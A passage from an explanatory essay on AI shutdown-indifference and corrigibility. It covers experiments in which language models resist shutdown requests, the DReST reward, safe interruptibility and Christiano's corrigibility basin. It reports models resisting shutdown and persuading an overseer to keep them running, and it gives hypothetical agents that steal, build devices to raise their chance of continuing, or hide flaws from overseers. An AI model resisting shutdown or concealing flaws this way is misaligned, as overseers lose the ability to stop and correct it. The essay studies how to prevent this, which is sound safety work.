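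Models also resisted for reasons other than suspicion. In recorded developer sessions, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 was warned about its token budget and decided to finish the fix quickly before the budget ran out. But on the coding benchmark, 52.1% of non-compliant responses gave no justification, and the reasons stated in the rest do not establish what caused the behavior.

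Together, these experiments suggest that current models usually comply when a request is clear and comes from someone with authority, but that an unfinished task sometimes outweighs the request. This looks more like a preference for complying that competes with other preferences than like exact indifference. However, the experiments measure only whether a model complied, not how much it would give up to avoid complying. Renaming a script takes almost no effort, so a model that does it could have a strong preference for continuing or a very weak one.

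The experiments also don't show what in training caused the resistance, because they vary the instructions given to trained models and not the training itself. Reward for finishing tasks could explain the resistance, but so could training to follow the user's first instruction or imitation of people who want to finish what they started. To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of a model on the same data and vary only the reward for an interrupted task.

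Another limit of ShutdownMod is that it tests only how models respond after a request arrives. A model that talked its operator out of making the request would count as fully compliant, even though it may not be indifferent to shutdown. Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and they note that goals acquired in training might produce more resistance.

### How close to exact is close enough

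An agent that is not exactly indifferent may still leave its shutdown button alone. As the first section explained, if the agent values continuing $\Delta$ more than shutting down and can lower the chance of shutdown by $\delta$ at a cost of $c$, it resists when

$$\delta\,\Delta > c.$$

This is a slight simplification. Soares and colleagues count what the agent gives up to resist only in cases where it continues, which makes resistance a little more attractive. If the button has a 50% chance of staying unpressed, the gap is 0.1, and the agent can lower the chance of a press by 40 percentage points, it will give up as much as 0.044 instead of 0.04.

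Whether a gap is harmless therefore depends on the easiest way the agent can find to resist shutdown. For a capable agent with broad access to computers, that might be a single command.

The gap may also grow with the stakes. Suppose an agent has learned to compensate itself for shutdown at 99% of the value of continuing. The table shows what it gains by lowering the chance of shutdown by 0.5, and whether it would give up 1 unit of value to do so.

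| Value of continuing | Gap $\Delta$ | Gain from resisting | Resists at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | No |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Yes |

The agent resists shutdown when continuing is worth more than 200. Compensation at 99.9% would raise this threshold to 2,000. So an agent with the same 1% error on every task could pass every test on small tasks and still resist on a large one.

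The outcome is different if the loss from resisting also grows with the stakes. Suppose that resisting delays the agent's work and loses it 1% of the value of continuing. The agent with 99% compensation gains only 0.5% of that value by resisting, so it never resists, whether continuing is worth 10 or a million. Thornley calls considerations like this resource-preserving reasons and argues that we cannot rely on them, because patient agents will often accept large losses. That argument is strongest when the agent has a lot to gain from continuing, but a proportional loss of 1% could be enough to deter a nearly indifferent agent.

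Training can reduce the gap only until it no longer affects behavior in the training environments. Suppose every method of resisting in training has a penalty of at least 0.1 and lowers the chance of shutdown by at most 0.5. An agent with a gap of 0.1 then gains at most 0.05 by resisting, so it never resists and gets the same reward as an indifferent agent. If it later finds a method that has a penalty of 0.001 and lowers the chance by 0.9, it resists, because the gain of 0.09 exceeds the penalty.

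Accepting approximate indifference makes a range of gaps safe, but the range may be narrow. Suppose that training does not influence the gap, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10. If the agent can change the chance of shutdown by 0.5 by giving up 0.01 units of utility, only gaps between −0.02 and 0.02 are safe, and the agent has a 0.2% chance of having one. If it must give up at least 1 unit to change the chance of shutdown by that much, the safe range is −2 to 2, and the chance of a safe gap rises to 20%. Increasing the utility an agent must give up to interfere with shutdown therefore helps a great deal, but most of these agents still end up outside the safe range.

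## Safety properties that training can be made to favor

The training setup determines whether the loss depends on an agent's attitude to shutdown, and designers can change that setup. They could reward shutting down exactly as much as continuing, but they would need to know how much continuing is worth. Thornley's proposal avoids this problem by aiming for incomplete preferences instead of exact indifference. Researchers have tested its reward function on small agents and language models.

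### A reward for varying the length of a run

A trajectory is one possible run of an agent, from its start to its shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent might prefer a run that finishes ten tasks to one of the same length that finishes nine, but it would have no preference between either of these and any shorter run. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so an agent prefers an option if it would choose it every time, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random.

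Reinforcement learning doesn't usually teach random choice, because in the standard setting there is always a best policy that takes the same action whenever the situation is the same. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, get around this with a series of short runs, or mini-episodes, that the agent cannot tell apart. The agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. In mini-episode $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

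$$\lambda^{N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length in the series, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. The constant $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Thornley and colleagues call this reward DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories".

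Dividing by $m$ gives a perfect short run and a perfect long run the same reward before the discount, even if the long run collects far more coins. The discount then reduces the reward for a length each time the agent repeats it. The table shows the rewards over four mini-episodes for an agent that always collects as much as it can, with two lengths and $\lambda=0.9$.

| Mini-episode | Long every time | Alternating long and short |
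|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 1.054 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 1.054 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.11 |

For example, an agent that ran long in the first two mini-episodes has $N=2$ in the third. If it runs long again, the exponent is $2-(3-1)/2=1$, so the reward is 0.9.

An agent that could count would alternate. This agent cannot observe or remember which mini-episode it is in, so it has to use the same probabilities every time. Suppose that it runs long with probability $p$ and the series has only two mini-episodes. It earns 1 in the first, and in the second it earns 0.949 for repeating the length or 1.054 for switching. Its expected total works out to

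$$2.001-0.21\,(p-\tfrac12)^2.$$

The total is highest at an even split and falls on both sides. Under an ordinary reward, the agent would instead do best by always choosing the length that collects more coins.

### The theorem and the first experiment

Thornley and colleagues measure an agent's neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, $-\sum_l p_l\log_2 p_l$, where $p_l$ is the probability of length $l$. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the expected fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. They prove that in any series of more than one mini-episode, every policy that maximizes expected DReST reward is maximally useful and maximally neutral.

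The part about usefulness is straightforward, because the discount factor is always positive and collecting more coins always raises the reward. The part about neutrality is correct for short series but fails for long ones. With two lengths and $\lambda=0.9$, a perfectly useful agent's expected total over $n$ mini-episodes is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}0.9^{-\frac{i-1}{2}}\Big[p\,(1-0.1p)^{i-1}+(1-p)(0.9+0.1p)^{i-1}\Big].$$

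For $n=64$, this is 66.9 at an even split and 67.6 at a 30–70 split. The factor for a neglected length keeps growing, so an agent that rarely chooses one length can collect very large rewards for it late in the series. If the agent first chose a length in the 64th mini-episode, it would earn about 28 times the normal reward. For $n=32$, the even split is best again.

The experiments in the paper used 64 mini-episodes and $\lambda=0.9$, yet the agents ended close to an even split, possibly because an update that credits each choice only with the reward from its own mini-episode moves the agents toward an even split, however long the series is. At any uneven split, choosing the rarer length earns more reward on average, so this update makes the agents more likely to choose it.

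In the main test, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. Ten agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time, and their average neutrality was 0.20. Ten agents trained with DReST had an average neutrality of 0.99. Their usefulness was 0.90, compared with 0.94 for the agents trained with the ordinary reward, and they learned about as quickly.

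DReST also trains agents to keep choosing at random when one of the options improves, as incomplete preferences require. In one grid, agents chose at random between a short run and a long run that each had a coin worth 1. In another, they still chose at random when the long run's coin was worth 2, although they reliably took the coin worth 2 over the coin worth 1 when both required a long run. Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each grid, so they had to infer that a single agent would show the whole pattern.

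### Why the split need not be exact

DReST has two independent advantages over hoping for exact indifference. First, the reward trains the agent toward neutrality. Second, the agent can still meet the target after small changes in its behavior. An agent that chooses the longer trajectory 60% of the time is choosing at random, and if training changes that probability to 58%, it still lacks a preference by Thornley's definition.

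Thornley and colleagues tested how closely the rewards for the two lengths need to match by leaving out the division by $m$, so that one length could earn more than the other. They fixed the value of one coin at 1 and varied the value of the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so agents chose each length at least 11% of the time. Designers would therefore need only a rough estimate of what each length is worth.

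The definition may be too broad, however, because language models assign some probability to every possible answer. Under this definition, a model that asks for more time in 99.5% of cases still lacks a preference about it. Whether such a heavily biased split is good enough depends on why random choice should lead an agent to leave its shutdown button alone.

An agent in the real world is never certain when it will shut down. It might have a 1% chance of an early shutdown if it resists and a 99% chance if it doesn't, but every shutdown time remains possible either way. Thornley calls an agent neutral if it never accepts a worse result at any given shutdown time in order to make some shutdown times more likely. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses time or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals, so a neutral agent would nearly always allow shutdown.

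Thornley and colleagues argue that a competent agent which chooses at random how long to run will also be neutral, because spending resources to change the odds would be wasteful. Suppose an agent can freely choose its run length in half of its decisions, and it chooses a long run 50% of the time. In the other half, chance decides, and the agent spends resources to raise the probability of a long run from 40% to 70%. It then runs long 60% of the time overall. It could reach the same 60% without spending anything by choosing a long run in 80% of its free choices and leaving the probability in the other half at 40%.

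This argument is weaker for a heavily biased agent. If the agent already runs long in 99% of its free choices, it can add only one more percentage point without giving anything up, so giving something up to run long more often is no longer an obvious waste. The argument also assumes that a long run is equally valuable in both kinds of decision. An agent might not care how long it runs on routine errands but care a great deal about having time to finish a major project, and giving something up for that time would make sense. Training on free choices would also have to cover cases like the project.

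### Tests on neural networks

The agents in the first experiment stored a separate set of probabilities for every situation, so they could not generalize to new grids. In *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. They used two standard policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C, with five random seeds each.

| Training | Neutrality on new grids | Usefulness on new grids |
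|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to roughly a 79–21 split if the agent behaves the same way in every grid. Agents trained with an ordinary reward were more useful than the DReST agents on the training grids but less useful on new ones. This surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting.

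They also fine-tuned two language models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. A typical prompt described a task such as writing a policy memo and offered a better and a worse result at the default shutdown time, and a better and a worse result with extra time. On 500 prompts about other kinds of tasks, training reduced the probability of choosing extra time from 99.5% to 49% for Qwen and from 79% to 50% for Llama. After training, both models almost never chose the worse result.

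The more important test used a kind of choice that the models had not seen in training. In one prompt, the model has to produce a speech, and it has a 60% chance of being shut down early and scoring 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down later and scoring 9. It can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but then it scores 3 or 8. A model that maximized its expected score would interfere, because this raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5. A neutral model would not, because interfering loses a point whichever shutdown time occurs.

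| Model | Average probability of interfering | Prompts where interfering was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

Training on free choices of length reduced the models' willingness to give something up for more time. More randomness alone would have moved the averages toward 0.5, but Qwen's passed 0.5 and Llama's moved further below it. A neutral agent would never interfere here, but a Qwen model that samples its answers would still do so about 30% of the time. If the model always gave its most likely answer, it would almost never interfere, but it would also pick the same length every time in a free choice, which Thornley defines as a preference.

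In three control tests, Qwen favored interfering when doing so improved the score at every shutdown time, was close to evenly split when interfering carried no penalty, and weakly avoided it when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each time. Llama tended to avoid interfering even when it improved every score. Some of Llama's improvement may therefore come from a general tendency to avoid options that mention changing the shutdown time, which is safe here but different from neutrality.

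In an earlier experiment, a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, could interfere more explicitly by influencing a human overseer to keep it running. DReST training reduced the rate of this interference from 91% to 47%. In all of these language-model tests, the prompts described the options and their effects, so the models did not have to discover a way to resist. The tests also compared the trained models with the original models, not with copies given the same amount of fine-tuning on an ordinary reward.

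### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that this method makes agents worse at their work. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect both coins on the grid. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a DReST agent presses it only some of the time, and would do the same even if the longer run offered a thousand more coins. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length.

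Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept their money. This reasoning ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise does the best it can for each possible run length and ignores its own influence on that length.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test. They suggest that developers keep the usual training tasks, where the agent mostly cannot affect when it shuts down, and add clear ways for it to change the length of a run, such as asking for more time. On tasks where the length is fixed, the agent maximizes its DReST reward simply by performing as well as it can.

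Thornley had already given a fuller answer. The agent is meant to choose randomly in training, where it knows how long each run will last. In real use, every option could lead to a run of any possible length. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent then maximizes expected utility as if it could not affect the chance of shutdown at each moment. Such an agent can still invest. Suppose it can earn its user \$1 now or \$3 at the next step, with a 1% chance of shutting down in between. If it gives the two possible lengths equal weight, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits.

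This answers the worry about random behavior but not all of Thorstad's objection. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn \$1 legally or steal \$2, and it earns another \$100 if it is still running at the next step. Stealing raises the chance of shutdown from 1% to 99%. The expected total is \$100 for working and \$3 for stealing, but a neutral agent steals because it gets an extra dollar whether or not it shuts down.

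Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be reckless in this way, but replies that they also let people shut them down, so developers can retrain this agent to dislike stealing and fix other problems as they appear. That works for mistakes that people notice in time and can undo. But it doesn't give the agent a general reason to stay out of trouble, so developers would have to supply reasons one at a time.

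Neutral agents can also have a reason to prepare in advance to resist shutdown. Suppose that an agent has already earned \$2 and faces a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent will earn nothing more and shut down late. If it lands tails, the agent will probably shut down early, but has a 20% chance of continuing to run and earning another \$3. Its average total among late shutdowns is \$2.50. If it first builds a robot that raises the 20% chance to 80%, that average rises to \$3.33, because a larger share of late shutdowns now include the extra \$3. The average among early shutdowns stays at \$2, so a neutral agent would build the robot if it could do so for free.

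The agent under utility indifference that built an arm to press its own button had a similar problem. Thornley argues that the problem is small in practice because the agent has to commit itself before it learns the result of the toss, and committing uses resources. Once the toss has happened, the agent no longer has a reason to spend resources on resistance. How often a capable agent could make such commitments with few resources is an open question.

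### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

DReST changes the reward. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) instead looks for learning rules under which interruptions do not teach an agent to avoid them. Q-learning, introduced earlier, is one. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After the agent earns reward $r$ and reaches a new situation $s'$, the rule is

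$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. SARSA replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the agent actually takes next.

In the earlier example, an operator interrupts the agent half the time on a route worth 10. If Q-learning's estimate starts at 5, which is the value SARSA would learn, it reaches 9.97 after 50 updates with a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting. It also approaches 10 from any other starting value.

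Q-learning's safe interruptibility is an example of an exact property that the optimizer favors. Interruptions lower the agent's rewards, but their effect on the learned values shrinks toward zero. Orseau and Armstrong also show how to repair SARSA by changing its update rule to use an action drawn from the agent's own policy, which is the action it would have taken without the operator.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations and that the agent can get from any of them to any other. Rewards must be bounded, and learning rates must shrink at a suitable speed. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation, so interruptions can become increasingly frequent only if they leave enough room for exploration.

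The interruption also has to replace the agent's action. If the agent takes the last step of the route and the operator then cuts the power half the time, the step often earns nothing in the agent's data. Q-learning then values the step at 5, and the agent learns to prefer a safer route. Designers therefore need a learning rule that treats interruptions as the operator's actions and not as consequences of the agent's own.

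Thornley and colleagues cite an experiment by Leike and colleagues (2017) that fits the theory. In a small grid, Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while A2C learned to resist it. Thornley and colleagues add that safe interruptibility does not work with policy-gradient methods, which are usually used to train language models. DReST has the opposite limitation, because it needs a method that can learn to choose randomly, which standard Q-learning cannot do.

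Even where it works, safe interruptibility only ensures that training never rewards the agent for avoiding interruption. An agent could still learn to resist by generalizing badly from other lessons, such as removing obstacles to its work. Cullen and colleagues describe a newer method by Hudson (2025) that changes the training environment. The agent learns to act, before a shutdown request arrives, as if it could reject the request without penalty, and to accept the request once it arrives.

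### Building in a symmetry

DReST has a symmetry of its own, because dividing by $m$ makes short and long runs interchangeable with respect to the reward. The discount for repetition then makes an even split between them an attractor.

A designer could also allow only symmetrical networks. In an unrestricted network, the parameters that a symmetry leaves unchanged form an invariant set, but a random start misses that set and ordinary training need not approach it. A symmetrical network could, for example, compute a score for continuing and a score for shutting down, then use their average for both options. Every setting of the parameters would then produce exact equality, so equality would no longer have measure zero among the networks that training can reach.

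Useful training works against this arrangement. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0. The averaged score is 5 for both, which is wrong by 5 in each case. Suppose also that another part of the network can add $b$ to the score for continuing and subtract $b$ from the score for shutting down. With half the squared error as the loss, the average loss is $\tfrac12(5-b)^2$, and with a step size of 0.1, training moves $b$ from 0 to 4.97 in 50 steps. The agent then favors continuing, even though the averaged part is still perfectly symmetrical.

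To prevent this, the designer would have to block every route from information about shutdown to the agent's choices. In a language model, that information is spread through ordinary text about deadlines, power supplies and operators. Complete symmetry would also defeat its purpose, because an agent that treated "continue" and "shut down" as interchangeable in every respect could not tell which its operator had asked for.

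A narrower symmetry would apply only to how the agent values outcomes, leaving it free to understand and obey instructions. But the reward must then have the same symmetry, or training will push against it. So shutting down must again earn exactly as much as continuing. Building in a symmetry can remove differences caused by random initialization, but not those caused by the reward.

### Training an agent to accept correction

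Designers can also reward the behavior they want directly by training the agent to stop when asked, and to accept changes to its goals. This target is open, and an ordinary loss can keep pulling the agent further inside it. Suppose that $p$ is the probability of complying with a request and the loss is $-\log p$. Under gradient flow, the log-odds of complying, $z$, grow at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=1-p=\frac{1}{1+e^z}.$$

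Starting from 50% compliance, the agent reaches 99% at about time 103 and 99.9% at about time 1,005. As with convergence to the maximum margin, progress slows, but training keeps increasing compliance.

This gives the behavior some protection against later training. If fine-tuning on another task lowers the log-odds of the behavior by 1, its probability falls only from 99.9% to about 99.7%. But fine-tuning can shift the log-odds by much more than 1, as it did with models' refusals of harmful requests.

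The loss can favor a behavior only if the training examples cover it. If every example begins with a shutdown request, training does not reward the agent for letting people make requests. The examples would also have to include chances to distract the operator, hide a problem or rush to finish before a request arrives, with a reward for not taking them.

Thornley gives four reasons such training might fail. Designers may reward the wrong behavior, or reward the right behavior and still have the agent learn the wrong lesson. They cannot reliably check which lesson it learned. And an agent that acquires other goals partway through may start to work against the rest of the training. By comparison, the length of a run is easy to observe, so designers can reward neutrality accurately even when they can't define every form of resistance.

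Training an agent to be neutral about when it shuts down may work better when combined with training it against resisting shutdown. If an agent values continuing 10,000 units more than shutting down and can lower the chance of shutdown by 0.5, a learned aversion to resisting has to outweigh an expected gain of 5,000 units to stop it. If the agent is neutral, an aversion worth 0.01 units is enough, because a neutral agent won't accept any loss to change when it shuts down. Thornley makes this point about "weak and patchy" aversions, which are unreliable as the only safeguard but help ensure that the agent always loses something by resisting.

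### Agents that help to correct themselves

In all the cases so far, the pull comes from training, but Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) describes one that comes from the agent itself. A corrigible agent, in Christiano's sense, helps its overseers notice and fix its mistakes and stay in control of it. Christiano argues that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible over time, because its overseers want it to and its goal is to help them. Corrigibility therefore has a "broad basin of attraction", and designers only have to get the agent close enough to it.

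Nothing in this argument requires the gradient to point toward corrigibility. The agent reports a flaw, people decide how to fix it, and the next round of training carries out the repair. A simple model shows what this process can achieve. Let $e$ be the size of the agent's remaining flaws. In each round, people and the agent together remove a fraction $r$ of them, while new training and new abilities add $s$:

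$$e\leftarrow(1-r)\,e+s.$$

If $r=0.3$ and $s=0.03$, flaws that start at 1 fall to about 0.13 after ten rounds and level off at $s/r=0.1$. That may be good enough for a target that tolerates small errors, such as a strong tendency to comply. It would not produce exact indifference, because each round adds new flaws and so the total never reaches zero.

One objection is that some flaws lead an agent to hide them. An agent that is honest about everything except its wish to keep running would report its other mistakes and hide that one. For that flaw $r$ is zero, and the flaw grows by 0.03 in every round. The edge of the basin is then close to the target in some directions, and designers may not know whether their agent is inside it. Christiano's claim holds only if the agent's errors don't reduce its willingness to help find errors.

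Another difficulty is that the agent relies on what its overseers want and notice. If they are easy to mislead, an agent that aims to satisfy them might learn to reassure them instead of informing them. If Yudkowsky is right that general competence works against accepting shutdown, $s$ also grows as the agent becomes more capable, and its overseers would have to find flaws faster to keep up.

An exactly indifferent agent is outside Christiano's basin because, although it doesn't interfere with its shutdown button, it has no reason to report that its indifference is fading. The same is true of a neutral agent, which would not give up anything to remain neutral. Either agent would take part in its own correction only if it also wanted to help its overseers.

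Thornley argues, more modestly, that neutral agents give people more attempts at alignment. Some researchers fear that developers must align a powerful AI correctly on the first critical try, because a misaligned one would not allow a second. If the agent allows shutdown, developers need to get only its neutrality right on that try and can correct its other goals afterward. But each correction is another round of training, and a reward for finishing tasks reduced neutrality to zero in the grid experiments. Developers would therefore have to keep DReST, or something like it, in every later round that lets the agent affect how long it runs.
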